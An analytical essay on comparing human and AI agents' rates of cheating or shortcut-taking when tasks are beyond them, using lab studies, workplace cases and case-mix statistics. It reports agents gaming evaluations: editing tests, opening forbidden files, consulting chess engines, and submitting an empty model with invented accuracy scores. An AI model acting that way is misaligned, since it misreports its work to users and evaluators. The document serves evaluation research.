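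A student who missed a round did not always have a low p. One who made eight words might well have made nine with a little luck, whereas one who made four had almost no chance. False claims were most common among the students who came closest to succeeding, which would not be expected if inability alone explained them. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify than a large one, and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

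The paper also breaks down its results by set of letters. On the easiest set, OADMHUP, 28 of the 53 students with a paid goal made nine words and 30 claimed to have done so. On the hardest, OASFKEV, 3 made nine words and 7 claimed to. Claims exceeded successes by 2 among 25 misses on the easy letters and by 4 among 50 on the hard ones, or 8% of misses in both cases. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that harder letters led to more false claims because more students missed the goal, and that those who missed it were no more likely to lie on the harder letters.

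Money was not the students' only concern. They could have taken all $14 without being caught, but only one took more than the answer sheet claimed, and the excess was one dollar. Most never made a false claim, and the 36 false claims in the paid group came from 16 people.

The study cannot show how often people take shortcuts on tasks they can do. A student who made nine words had nothing to overstate, so the rate on successful rounds had to be zero. Students could have saved effort in other ways, such as copying words from a neighbour, but the researchers did not measure this.

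### Weaker players in a tournament

In *Does competition enhance performance or cheating?* (working paper 2007, journal article 2010), Schwieren and Weichselbaumer observed a wider range of shortcuts. Sixty-five students in Barcelona solved computer mazes for half an hour and kept their own tally. The game had one button that solved a maze automatically and another that flagged wrong turns, and the instructions prohibited using either. Students could also switch to easier mazes or write down more mazes than they had solved. Hidden software captured the screen at every mouse click.

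About half the students earned 30 cents per maze. The others competed in groups of six, in which the student with the highest tally earned €1.80 per maze and the other five got only the €3 that everyone received for coming. The researchers counted a student as cheating if he or she used any of the forbidden aids or overstated the tally by more than one maze. They then split the students at the median of 27 mazes actually solved:

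| | Weaker players | Stronger players |
|---|---|---|
| Paid per maze | 4 of 14 cheated (29%) | 8 of 18 cheated (44%) |
| Winner takes all | 10 of 17 cheated (59%) | 4 of 16 cheated (25%) |

Competition barely changed the overall cheating rate, which was 37.5% with pay per maze and 42.4% in the tournament. But it doubled the rate among weaker players, and their average overstatement rose from 1.9 mazes to 4.9. The increase at first seemed limited to women, who solved fewer mazes on average than men. Once the analysis allowed competition to affect weak and strong players differently, sex no longer made a significant difference. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer suggest that weak players either felt entitled to cheat in a contest they had no fair chance of winning or wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score.

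The groups are very small. Ten cheaters among 17 players are compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 82%, and four among 16 with a rate of 7% to 52%. The rise among weaker players is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.046, where p is the p-value, not honest ability).

It is also unclear what honest success means here. With pay per maze, there is no target. In the tournament, the target is to win, and since one player in six wins, the average chance of winning honestly is one in six. If weaker players never win, the average for stronger players is about one in three. So the experiment compares people who have almost no chance with people who have a modest one, and both groups would usually fail. Cheating mostly failed too, as only one cheater won a tournament because of it. Inflating a tally is therefore a shortcut if the task is to solve mazes, but usually a failed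 attempt at one if the task is to win.

A more serious problem is that the measure of ability comes from the same half hour as the cheating. A student who decides early to inflate the tally has less reason to keep solving mazes, and may therefore be classed as a weak player. A supervised round beforehand would have avoided this. This is less of a problem in the word game, because students marked their answers only after finishing all the rounds, although some may have tried less hard if they expected to mark their own work.

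The results of the two experiments seem to conflict, since people just short of the goal cheated most in the word game, while people well behind cheated most in the maze tournament. This may be because students in the word game knew exactly how large a lie they needed, whereas nobody in the tournament knew the winning score. Schwieren and Weichselbaumer doubt that their tournament result holds everywhere. They note that top athletes also take banned drugs, perhaps because a small advantage can decide a contest between evenly matched rivals.

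Management researchers have disagreed about whether goals do systematic harm outside the laboratory. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) replies to the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, two leading advocates of goal setting. It compares goals to a strong medicine that needs careful prescription and monitoring.

### Why dice and coins cannot answer the question

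Many experiments on dishonesty avoid the difficulty of measuring ability by using pure chance. In a typical one, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and gets money for a six. The experimenter can't tell who lied but knows that honest reports would include a six about one time in six. If everyone who rolls a six reports it, and a share L of the others lie, then

share reporting a six = 1/6 + (5/6) × L.

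If 40% report a six, for instance, L is 28%. For a coin toss, both fractions in the formula are 1/2. L looks like a conditional shortcut rate because it is the share of people with an unfavourable result who lie.

In die-roll studies, an unfavourable result reflects bad luck rather than ability. Every participant has the same one-in-six chance of a paying roll, so the studies can't compare stronger and weaker workers. An experimenter could change the odds by paying for fives as well, but this would still not show how people behave when a task is beyond them, because the lie replaces no honest work and nobody has spent an hour failing. People may also feel differently about misreporting a die roll than about claiming a skill they lack. These studies can show how willing people are to lie for money when nobody can catch them, and perhaps how this varies between groups, but they can't show how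 that willingness changes with p.

### Blocked goals and Merton's strain theory

In workplaces, people usually have real work that a shortcut could replace, and more reason to care about the target. The best-known explanation of what happens when they can't reach it comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938) distinguishes the goals a society teaches people to want from the means it accepts for reaching them. People who keep the goal but can't or won't use the accepted means may turn to others, which Merton called innovation, a term he used for fraud as well as invention.

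Innovation is one of five responses in Merton's scheme. Conformists accept both the goal and the means. Ritualists give up on the goal but keep following the rules, retreatists abandon both, and rebels want to replace both. *Anomie and Strain* (2003) argues that Merton actually had two theories and did not always distinguish them. His theory of anomie is about whole societies, whose norms weaken when the culture stresses goals more than the proper means. His strain theory is that people are more likely to break rules when the legitimate route to a goal is closed to them. It is the strain theory that resembles the inability account of shortcuts.

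Strain theory doesn't specify how often people choose innovation over the other responses, so it can't supply a conditional shortcut rate, but it does suggest that the rate depends on how strongly people still want the goal. *Robert K. Merton*, an overview of his work, reports that he thought this kind of deviance becomes widespread only where people believe that anyone can succeed, because a caste society limits what its lower ranks hope for. Perhaps students with four words seldom claimed nine for a similar reason, because they had already stopped thinking of the goal as theirs. That is speculation, and Merton was writing about social classes, not one-minute word games.

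### More training than the calendar allows

Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, a US Army War College monograph, describe officers who certified training that had not taken place. They cite a 2002 War College study which found that company commanders had 256 days a year available for 297 days of required training. The commanders could not complete at least 41 days of it, or 14%. In 2012, Army inspectors found the same problem in units preparing for deployment. Companies at all 16 locations they visited could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

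Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but usually gave examples after about 20 minutes. One captain described squads of nine in which the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times, once under each squad member's name. Another unit met its quarterly requirement for sexual assault training by calling the platoons together around a radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls."

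There is strong evidence that the whole workload was impossible, at least for the years of the two reviews. Most of the individual tasks were easy, however, such as the online course, which took about 15 minutes. An officer's p was therefore close to one for almost any single requirement and zero for all of them together, so the claim that officers faced impossible tasks has to refer to the year's training as a whole. An agent in a typical test rarely faces this problem because it has a separate budget for each task.

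Wong and Gerras state that officers routinely lie, but they give no rate. If their account is accurate, officers must have falsely certified nearly all the training they left undone, because units showed almost 100% compliance and admitting non-compliance was seldom a real option. This is only a rough bound, since it relies on conversations with officers whom the researchers did not select at random, and nobody compared the certificates with what soldiers had actually done. Much of the training also seems to have been done badly rather than skipped. Given 20 tasks, one officer said, "we're gonna half-ass 15 and hope you ignore the other five."

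Overload can't be the only cause, either. Officers also made up dates for required counselling sessions with their subordinates, and falsely reported visits to soldiers' homes because they felt uncomfortable going. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three*, a reprint of the last part of the monograph, Wong and Gerras accept that the practice may be very old and common in most large bureaucracies. Separating the effect of overload from that of habit would require comparing these units with others whose required training fitted in the time available.

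### The 14-day target for veterans' appointments

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, had a target of seeing new patients within 14 days. Senior officials set it in 2011 and tied bonuses to it (Medical Xpress, 2014). In 2014, after allegations that staff were hiding long waits, the VA sent teams to 731 facilities and interviewed 3,772 staff. The VA's *Access Audit* (2014) concluded that the target was "simply not attainable", because demand was growing and clinics had too few appointment slots.

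The clerks who booked appointments could not create more slots, but they could make waits look shorter. The department measured waits from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. Suppose a patient asks for an appointment as soon as possible and the first free slot is six weeks away. If the clerk enters that slot's date as the desired date, the recorded wait is zero.

Of the 3,036 staff who answered the relevant question, 13% said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient asked for. At least one respondent said so at 107 of the 140 main facilities, but more than a quarter of respondents said so at only 20. The interviews suggest that the practice was widespread but not usual at most facilities. Some of these instructions may have followed the department's rules, which let a doctor's chosen date override the patient's. The interviewers did not ask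 whether this was the reason, and the auditors warned that their findings could not identify deliberate deception. The audit therefore does not support PBS NewsHour's description of the 13% as schedulers who had been told to falsify reports.

The 13% is also the share of people who received an instruction, not the share who followed it or the share of appointments with a false date. Other answers suggest that the behaviour may have been much more common than the instruction. In the audit's analysis of written explanations, 71% of respondents said they had previously offered patients the available dates and let them choose a "desired" one. Another 8% had picked the desired date from the available ones without properly asking the patient. Many said they had misunderstood the policy until recent training. If shortcuts are judged by their effect rather than by what the worker was thinking, offering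 only the available dates might count too, and the share of staff who ever took one could be anywhere from under a tenth to well over two-thirds.

A smaller investigation in Phoenix, where the scandal began, gives something closer to a rate per task. The VA Office of Inspector General's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), examined a statistical sample of 226 first appointments in primary care. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days, with 43% of patients (97) waiting more than 14 days. The investigators found an average of 115 days, with about 84% (about 190) waiting more than 14. So at least 93 late appointments, roughly half of the total late, appeared in the records as on time.

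That looks like a conditional shortcut rate of about 50%, but much of the discrepancy may have had causes other than shortcuts. The VA Office of Inspector General attributed most of it to the time between a patient's request and the creation of the appointment. Part of that delay was a backlog of telephone requests, which staff printed out and for a while held for a month or two before adding the patients to the waiting list. The investigators had not yet established who was responsible or whether those people had meant to hide the delays. The investigators chose Phoenix because of the allegations, so its rate is probably not typical of other hospitals.

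In the Phoenix sample, 16% of the patients did get an appointment within 14 days. The system as a whole could not meet the target, but p for a particular booking depended on the clinic and the week. The Department of Veterans Affairs asked staff how often a lack of slots caused problems and whether they had received instructions about dates. The auditors planned to interview only about ten people per facility, which they considered too few for statistically valid comparisons between sites, so the answers may not show whether dates were altered more often where slots were scarcer.

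Pressure from supervisors also makes it hard to tell whether the clerk or the supervisor chose the shortcut. Respondents at 24 sites said they felt threatened or coerced into entering particular dates. Some staff at two sites reported being formally reprimanded for refusing to alter dates or for raising concerns. A clerk in that position may have changed a date to avoid punishment, whether or not an unattainable target alone would have led them to do so.

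### Which human rates could stand beside an agent's

The most usable human figures come from the word game. Students with a paid goal falsely claimed success in 13% of all the rounds they missed and in 8% of those they missed by at least two words. The 8% is closer to a rate on tasks beyond the person's ability because it excludes near misses, though it still includes some people who could have made nine words on a better try. The corresponding rate for an agent is how often it reports success after failing a task when it believes nobody will check. GPT-5's 76% on impossible repository tasks measures something different, because the agent had to find a way past the altered tests. A fair human comparison would give programmers the same contradictory tests, which neither laboratory study did.

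The unit of counting affects shortcut rates as much as the task does. In the paid group of the word game, 30% of students made at least one false claim over seven rounds, but the rate per missed round was 13%. The 59% from the maze tournament is a rate per person over half an hour, so the comparable figure for an agent is the share of its long runs that contain any shortcut. Comparing the 59% with a rate per short task would make people look worse than they are. A human rate also averages over people who differ widely (most students never cheated in the word game), whereas repeated runs of one model vary only by chance and circumstances.

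None of the workplace cases gives a shortcut rate that can be compared with an agent's. The 13% figure for VA schedulers refers to instructions rather than actual shortcuts, the Phoenix figure mixes shortcuts with backlogs, and the Army monograph contains no count. The cases are still useful evidence that experienced adults in responsible jobs take shortcuts when targets are out of reach and failure is hard to admit. Students in the word game could admit a miss by ticking a box and losing $2, which is much easier than telling a commander that a company's training is incomplete. The laboratory rates may therefore be too low for workplaces with this kind of pressure, though they may be too high for workplaces where other people check the work.

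The largest gap in these data is the lack of a measure of p that is independent of the cheating. Neither experiment first tested people under supervision and then gave them similar tasks with a shortcut available. Neither included experienced workers doing jobs that last hours or days, which developers increasingly give to agents. The word game's records could partly fill the gap in measuring p without a new experiment. They contain each student's work from seven rounds with letter sets of known difficulty, so a researcher could use six rounds to estimate a student's chance of making nine words in the remaining round, and then check whether false claims become more or less common as that chance approaches zero.

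## Whether to compare rates conditional on inability

Estimating p for many workers and tasks is slow and expensive, especially when the workers are people. It is worth doing only if comparisons of shortcut rates should account for inability. There are several objections to accounting for it, or to treating that as enough.

### The argument for conditioning

The argument has four premises:

1. People who compare shortcut rates want to know how the workers behave, meaning what each would do in a given situation.
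2. A worker takes more shortcuts on tasks it cannot do honestly.
3. Agents face such tasks more often than people do.
4. Agents face them more often because of how evaluators and employers assign tasks, not because of how the workers behave.

If all four are true, overall shortcut rates depend on both how workers behave and which tasks they are assigned. Anyone studying behaviour should then compare rates separately for tasks the workers could do and tasks they could not.

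There is good evidence that inability raises shortcut rates among agents in a fixed environment, and weaker evidence that it does so among people. On benchmarks, and probably in ordinary use, agents also face more infeasible tasks than people do. Several of the objections are to the other two premises, which concern the purpose of the comparison and the source of the difference in ability.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the same reasoning in statistics to a dispute in London in the winter of 1843–44. The reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by their average age at death. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied that no two districts have the same mix of ages. In a district full of young families, many people will die young even if the district is healthy. Neison therefore calculated what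 each district's average would have been if its population had the same mix of ages as London's. The argument for conditioning treats relative difficulty the way Neison treated age.

Adjustments of this kind can change a ranking almost completely. In *Hospital performance comparison of inpatient fall rates*, 20 hospitals counted as poor performers and three as good ones based on raw fall rates. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals' patients, 18 of the 20 no longer counted as poor and none of the three counted as good. The study treats the adjusted ranking as correct, which assumes that the adjustment captured the patients' risks well enough.

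The earlier invented example gave the person and the agent identical behaviour. A more realistic one lets them differ:

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks the worker can solve | 95% | 40% |
| Shortcut rate on those tasks | 2% | 1% |
| Shortcut rate on the rest | 30% | 40% |
| Overall shortcut rate | 3.4% | 24.4% |

The agent's overall shortcut rate is about seven times the person's, but it takes shortcuts half as often as the person on tasks it can do and a third more often on tasks it can't.

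### What the employer has to pay for

An employer who assigns 1,000 tasks in these proportions gets 34 shortcuts from the person and 244 from the agent, and has to find and repair the damage from all of them, whatever the cause. On this view, the comparison is meant to show what each worker will cost the employer, so it doesn't matter which of the 244 occurred on tasks the agent couldn't do.

The employer is right about the cost, but 24.4% is the agent's rate on the evaluators' tasks. The rate would be the same on the employer's tasks only if the agent could solve 40% of those too. An overall rate is the right measure for this purpose, provided it comes from the work the employer has in mind.

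Education researchers have faced the same difference of purpose. *The Estimation of School Effects* (Raudenbush and Willms, 1995) describes two effects a school can have on a pupil's results. Parents choosing a school want to know how much better their child would do there than at a typical school, whether because of the teaching, the other pupils or the neighbourhood. Officials judging the staff want to know the effect of the staff's own work, so they have to compare schools in similar circumstances. The employer is in the parents' position. But even parents would go wrong by comparing raw exam averages, which partly reflect which children each school admits, as critics complained when British schools had to publish their results.

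Unlike most parents, an employer can also change the circumstances. If the employer in the example could identify the tasks the agent can't do and give them to someone else, the agent's shortcut rate would fall to 1%. If not, the employer would still know to check the agent's work most carefully on the hardest tasks. An employer who saw only the 24.4% figure would not learn of either option.

### Whether ability is part of what is being judged

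Another objection is that a worker's ability affects how often they take shortcuts, so the comparison should count it. A competent electrician has little reason to hide a bad joint behind plaster, and her customers are safer partly because she is competent. Comparing her with a poor electrician only on jobs that are equally hard for each of them would ignore that advantage.

This objection exposes a weakness in the fourth premise. An agent can have a low p because an evaluator gave it a harder task than a person would get, or because it is worse than a person at the same task. On the freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected, the agents had a low p because they were less able than the professionals who had completed the same projects. Conditioning on p removes the effects of both task assignment and ability. A researcher who wants to remove only the effect of task assignment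 should give people and agents the same tasks and compare their overall shortcut rates.

Such a comparison still would not separate skill from honesty, and the two need different remedies. A developer can reduce shortcuts by making an agent better at its work or by making it less willing to take them when the work goes badly. An agent that improves only in skill may take shortcuts just as often on the tasks it still cannot do. Reporting each worker's ability alongside the conditional rates credits competence while still showing how often workers take shortcuts on tasks they cannot do.

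Knowing one's limits is harder to treat as a separate skill, because it seems to be part of honesty. A careful worker turns down tasks that are beyond her, so she rarely has a reason to take a shortcut. If the records include only the tasks she accepted, her caution affects neither of her conditional rates. Suppose a manager offers her 200 tasks she can't do. She hands back 150 and takes a shortcut on 15 of the other 50. Her shortcut rate is 30% of the tasks she kept but 7.5% of all 200. The second rate is fairer for this purpose, and it is still conditional on inability. The objection is therefore a good reason to count every task offered, including those a worker declines through an exit option, but not to go back to overall rates.

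The opposite misjudgement needs no special treatment. If a worker takes a shortcut because he wrongly believes he can't do a task, that shortcut counts toward his shortcut rate on tasks he can do.

### Explaining a shortcut without excusing it

When an analyst conditions on inability and attributes most of an agent's shortcuts to hard tasks, critics may suspect the analyst of excusing them. If an accountant invents figures because the real accounts won't balance, the difficulty explains the fraud but does not make it acceptable.

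But a conditional rate does not discount any shortcuts. In the example, the agent takes shortcuts on 40% of the tasks it can't do and 24.4% of tasks overall, so an analyst who reports only the overall rate hides the worse figure.

How far inability excuses a shortcut depends largely on whether the worker had an honest alternative. Agents given the strict version of Zhong and colleagues' repository instructions had one. They could not honestly solve tasks whose tests contradicted the description, but they were told to stop and explain the fault. GPT-5 still passed 54% of these tasks, compared with 66% under looser instructions, so the strict wording prevented only a small part of the shortcut-taking.

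In an even clearer case from *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein that would bind to a given target, so that a manager could assess its ability. After a checking program rejected its designs seven times, it went looking for a colleague's designs. It wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file, but it opened the file in its next action. The rejections may explain why it opened the file at that point, but it had already stated the reason not to.

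A chess experiment in the same paper is more favourable to the agents. It repeats a test by Dean Valentine in which an agent plays against a strong chess engine and can cheat by asking another engine for moves. The original instructions said the aim was to measure the agent's "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". With that wording, GPT-6 Astra cheated in 18 of 20 games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6 of 20. When the researchers changed this one sentence to refer to the agent's chess ability "with other players", the counts fell to 3 and 0.

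The opponent was the same under both wordings, so the agents' chance of winning honestly probably changed very little. *CheatBench* suggests that an obviously impossible task leaves an agent unsure what its user expects. No agent can beat the best engines by its own play, so an agent might conclude that the user wants it to use an engine. If so, some shortcuts on impossible tasks are misunderstandings, which are easier to excuse than cheating on a task that is merely too hard. This is why the benchmark's own tasks are meant to look achievable.

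### Better agents get harder tasks

If the agent in the example improved until it could do 80% of its tasks, its overall shortcut rate would fall to 8.8%. But developers might then give it a harder benchmark, as they did after SWE-bench Verified. If it could do only 40% of the new tasks, its overall rate would return to 24.4%.

A critic could argue from this that agents normally face a large share of infeasible tasks. As agents improve, their users move them from answering questions to working on professional projects and open mathematical problems. Adjusting for case mix would then describe how an agent would behave on a mix of tasks that nobody will give it.

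This is a sound warning about forecasts. A developer can't assume that shortcuts will disappear as models improve, because users may keep assigning harder tasks. Difficulty is less certain to rise in ordinary work than on benchmarks. Many employers need the same invoices processed every month and may prefer to leave an agent on work it does reliably.

The overall rate would fall and rise as the share of feasible tasks moved away from 40% and back, even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. The conditional rates also show where an improvement would matter. Halving the agent's rate on tasks it can't do, from 40% to 20%, would lower its overall rate to 12.4%. Halving its rate on tasks it can do would lower the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

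Real conditional rates probably change as models improve, because training changes an agent's willingness to take shortcuts and its skill at finding them. An evaluator would have to measure the rates again for each new model.

### Skill at finding shortcuts

A worker has to find a shortcut before taking it, which may require searching a file system for a hidden answer, reading someone else's code or noticing that a checker tests only a few cases. These skills differ from honest ability, though they probably overlap with it. Two workers with the same p can therefore have different shortcut rates if one is better at finding shortcuts.

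If finding a usable shortcut and deciding to take it are separate steps, then

conditional shortcut rate = chance of finding a shortcut × chance of taking it once found.

The agent's 40% shortcut rate on tasks it can't do might come from finding a shortcut on 80% of them and taking it half the time. The person's 30% might come from finding one on 40% of the tasks they can't do and taking it three-quarters of the time. The person would then be more willing to cheat, despite having the lower rate.

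*CheatBench* provides evidence that agents differ both in how often they find a shortcut and in how often they take one they have found. Most of its tasks contain a planted clue, such as photo metadata that reveals where the answer file is. The paper compares two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three current ones on 69 matched examples of four kinds of task. The earlier models found fewer of the clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Across all the examples each model attempted, Gemini 2.5 Pro never cheated when locating photographs or designing proteins, whereas Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated every time. A zero rate like Gemini 2.5 Pro's may partly reflect a failure to find the clue, so it is weak evidence of honesty.

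Zhong and colleagues found a related effect with p fixed at zero. Agents passed the impossible version of a repository task more often when the original task had been easy. They suggest that an agent may need to understand the software before it can take a shortcut, and that this takes longer in the harder cases. Matching on p would treat all the impossible tasks as equally hard, even though some had easier shortcuts.

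Agents in the same study also differed in the range of shortcuts they used. On the conflicting repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful shortcuts, while GPT-5 and o3 used four different methods, each more than 14% of the time. Preventing edits to the tests was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. The ranking of two agents can therefore depend on which shortcuts an evaluator leaves open. This problem is worse when the comparison includes people, because they may know different shortcuts, such as which supervisor does not read reports, and never think of searching a log file.

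Leaving one factor unmatched can reverse the result of a comparison. Keiding and Clayton describe a nineteenth-century study in which the statistician Harald Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. If doctors had died at the same rates as other Danish men of their age, there would have been 301 deaths, so medicine seemed to be an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and other towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard also adjusted for where they lived, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors seemed healthier than their neighbours. A comparison matched on honest ability alone could mislead in the same way if agents are much better or much worse than people at finding shortcuts.

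Researchers could tell every worker where the shortcut is, so that skill at finding it no longer matters. But workers may take this as permission to use it or as a test, and either could change what they do. In most cases it is better to record whether each task had a shortcut, whether the worker found it, and whether the worker took it.

Even then, dividing the rate into two steps needs care, because looking for a shortcut can itself be a choice. *CheatBench* does not count coming across a clue as cheating, but an agent that searches for an answer file after its honest attempts fail has already begun to misbehave. The share of found shortcuts that each worker took would not capture that search. This objection is not a reason to return to overall rates, which depend on the same skill, but it does mean that matching on p is not enough to judge willingness fairly.

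### Splitting a difference with Kitagawa's method

Once researchers have the conditional rates and the case mix, they can work out how much each contributes to an overall difference. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method in 1955. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the formula and shows that the method is a special case of one economists use to study wage gaps.

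The method divides tasks into categories, which here are the tasks a worker can solve and the tasks it can't. Write wA and wP for the shares of the agent's and the person's tasks that fall in a category, and rA and rP for their shortcut rates in it. The agent's overall rate minus the person's is the sum of two parts:

case-mix part = sum over categories of (wA − wP) × (rA + rP) / 2

behaviour part = sum over categories of (rA − rP) × (wA + wP) / 2

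The case-mix part multiplies each difference in shares by the average of the two shortcut rates. The behaviour part multiplies each difference in rates by the average of the two shares. For the example, in percentage points:

| | Tasks the worker can solve | Tasks the worker cannot solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | −0.55 × 1.5 = −0.825 | 0.55 × 35 = 19.25 | 18.425 |
| Behaviour | −1 × 0.675 = −0.675 | 10 × 0.325 = 3.25 | 2.575 |

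Of the 21.0-point gap, about 18.4 points come from case mix and 2.6 from behaviour. The behaviour part is small because it combines two opposite differences. The agent takes shortcuts less often than people on tasks it can do, which narrows the gap by 0.7 points, but more often on the rest, which widens it by about 3.3.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the shares and rates, not records of individual cases. A developer could therefore publish enough for others to repeat the calculation without releasing its agents' transcripts.

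Kitagawa's behaviour part, 2.6 points, is an average of two comparisons, each made on a single mix of tasks. With the person's mix, the agent's overall rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%, which is 0.45 points below the person's 3.4%. With the agent's mix, the person's overall rate would be 18.8%, which is 5.6 points below the agent's 24.4%. The agent-minus-person differences are therefore −0.45 and 5.6, and an analyst could report either one instead of their average. Keiding and Clayton explain that standardising rates to one population or the other answers a question about a different target, so neither result is a mistake.

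Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version, which reports the interaction between mix and behaviour separately. With the person's figures as the baseline, it attributes 15.4 points to case mix, −0.45 to behaviour and 6.05 to the interaction. The interaction is large because the agent does worst, relative to the person, on the tasks that make up most of its work. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) used both versions to study how AI is changing the demand for labour, and reached consistent conclusions. In the shortcut example, the two versions give the behaviour part opposite signs, so an analyst should report the interaction or, better, the four conditional rates.

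A similar problem arises when researchers adjust for inability with a statistical model that assumes it has the same effect on everyone. Inability adds 28 points to the person's shortcut rate and 39 to the agent's. A model with a single effect would not show that the agent is better on one kind of task and worse on the other. Nicholl (2007), in *Case‐mix adjustment in non‐randomised observational evaluations*, calls this error the constant risk fallacy and warns that it can make an adjusted comparison more biased than the raw one.

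The behaviour part includes everything that affects shortcut rates apart from the categories in the calculation, such as instructions, supervision and skill at finding shortcuts. If the agent's infeasible tasks are harder than the person's, it includes that difference too. It would therefore also be wrong to treat the behaviour part as a measure of character. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* describes the equivalent mistake in medicine, where analysts adjust for some differences and attribute whatever remains to the quality of care. In one British case, differences in how hospitals coded and admitted patients could explain effects that might have been mistaken for differences in care.

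For agents, these other influences can be larger than any gap in the example. In *CheatBench*, Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 41.6% with its developer's own agent software to 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. The model was the same, so at least some of what is labelled as behaviour in a decomposition depends on the software as well as the model.

### Which rate to use for which question

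*Replacing a worker in a given job.* The employer needs the agent's overall rate on that job's tasks. The 2.95% figure is the wrong estimate because it assumes that the agent could solve 95% of those tasks, as the person can. If the agent could solve 80%, its overall rate would be 8.8%, and it would need to be able to solve about 94% to match the person's 3.4%. A trial on a random sample of the job's tasks would measure the overall rate without an estimate of p, if the employer can detect the shortcuts. The trial should also include the employer's usual instructions, checks and ways of handing work back.

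When a trial isn't possible, the employer needs conditional rates to predict the agent's behaviour under a new assignment. The employer estimates the share of new tasks that the agent could solve and weights the two rates accordingly. If better screening raised that share from 40% to 90%, the predicted overall rate would be 4.9%. If the agent moved to harder work and could solve only 20%, the predicted rate would be 32.2%.

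These predictions assume that the conditional rates will carry over to the new work, which is risky if anything besides difficulty changes. In *CheatBench*, telling GPT-6 Astra to solve the problem without help and submit its own work cut its average cheating score from 47.4% to 4.2%. The same instruction slightly raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, from 74.9% to 79.6%. Predictions are therefore safest when the new job has the same instructions, software and opportunities for shortcuts as the old one.

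To judge which worker is more willing to take shortcuts, researchers should compare conditional rates at the same p, under the same rules and with the same shortcuts available, and record who found the shortcuts. Raudenbush and Willms similarly conclude that isolating the effect of a school's staff requires far more data than estimating the total effect that matters to parents. They recommend upper and lower bounds on how much the staff effect varies between schools, because most studies do not measure what staff do. Bounds would also suit shortcut rates when researchers know only roughly which workers could have done which tasks.

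Even perfect data may not produce a single ranking. In the example, if the person and the agent could each solve the same share of their tasks, the agent would take fewer shortcuts overall than the person when that share was above about 91% and more when it was below. Calling either one the more honest worker therefore requires specifying the tasks.

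## Estimating whether a worker could have solved the task honestly

To calculate conditional rates, researchers have to know whether honest work would have succeeded, and an attempt that ends in a shortcut doesn't show this. One of Thaman's tasks asks the agent to build and test a machine-learning model in five steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy scores, describing this in its reasoning as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". The agent might have been able to finish honestly within the 15-minute limit, but we can't tell from this run because it stopped doing the honest work when it took the shortcut.

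### Four kinds of inability

An honest attempt can be hopeless, or seem hopeless, for different reasons:

| Situation | Honest ability (p) | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the task within the rules | Zero for every worker | A review finds a contradiction in the task or a fault in its checker |
| The task is beyond this worker | Low for this worker, higher for others | Others succeed within the same limits, and extra time does not help this worker |
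| The time or budget is too small | Low within the limits, higher without them | The worker succeeds more often when the limits are relaxed |
| The worker wrongly believes the task is impossible | Possibly high | The worker predicts failure but succeeds once the shortcut is gone |

An impossible task needs repair, a task beyond one worker's ability can go to another worker, and a task with too little time needs a longer deadline. Shortcut rates may also differ across these situations. The coding agents, for example, hard-coded answers far more often on defective problems than on sound ones.

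Tests often combine several reasons why a worker might fail to solve a task honestly. The hard versions of Thaman's tasks add work and tighten limits, so a failure could be due to lack of skill or lack of time. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is "difficult or impossible". GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% could come mostly from impossible tasks, mostly from difficult ones, or equally from both.

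Wrongly believing that a task is impossible doesn't directly lower a worker's p, but it can lower the measured value. The worker may give up early even when there is no shortcut, and will then look like someone who lacks the skill. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher could tell a random half of the workers that others have solved the task. If that half succeeds more often, the belief caused some of the failures.

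### Principal stratification

Medical statisticians have a similar difficulty with patients who die during a trial. Suppose a trial measures quality of life after two years. Patients who have died have no quality of life to measure, and the treatment itself may affect who dies. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented example with four types of patient:

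| Type of patient | Share | Average quality of life if treated | Average if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Would live only if treated | 40% | 600 | None |
| Would live only if untreated | 20% | None | 800 |
| Would die either way | 20% | None | None |

The treatment raises quality of life by 200 points for the patients who would live either way, the only ones with a quality of life to compare under both conditions. But in a large randomised trial of all these patients, the treated survivors would average 700 and the untreated survivors 750, so the treatment would seem to reduce quality of life by 50 points. This comparison is misleading because the two groups of survivors contain different types of people.

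Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping patients into "principal strata" based on what would happen to them under each treatment, rather than what did happen. Treatment can't change a patient's stratum, so researchers can use strata like age or any other characteristic fixed before the trial. But they can't observe a patient's stratum directly, because they see what happens to each patient under only one treatment.

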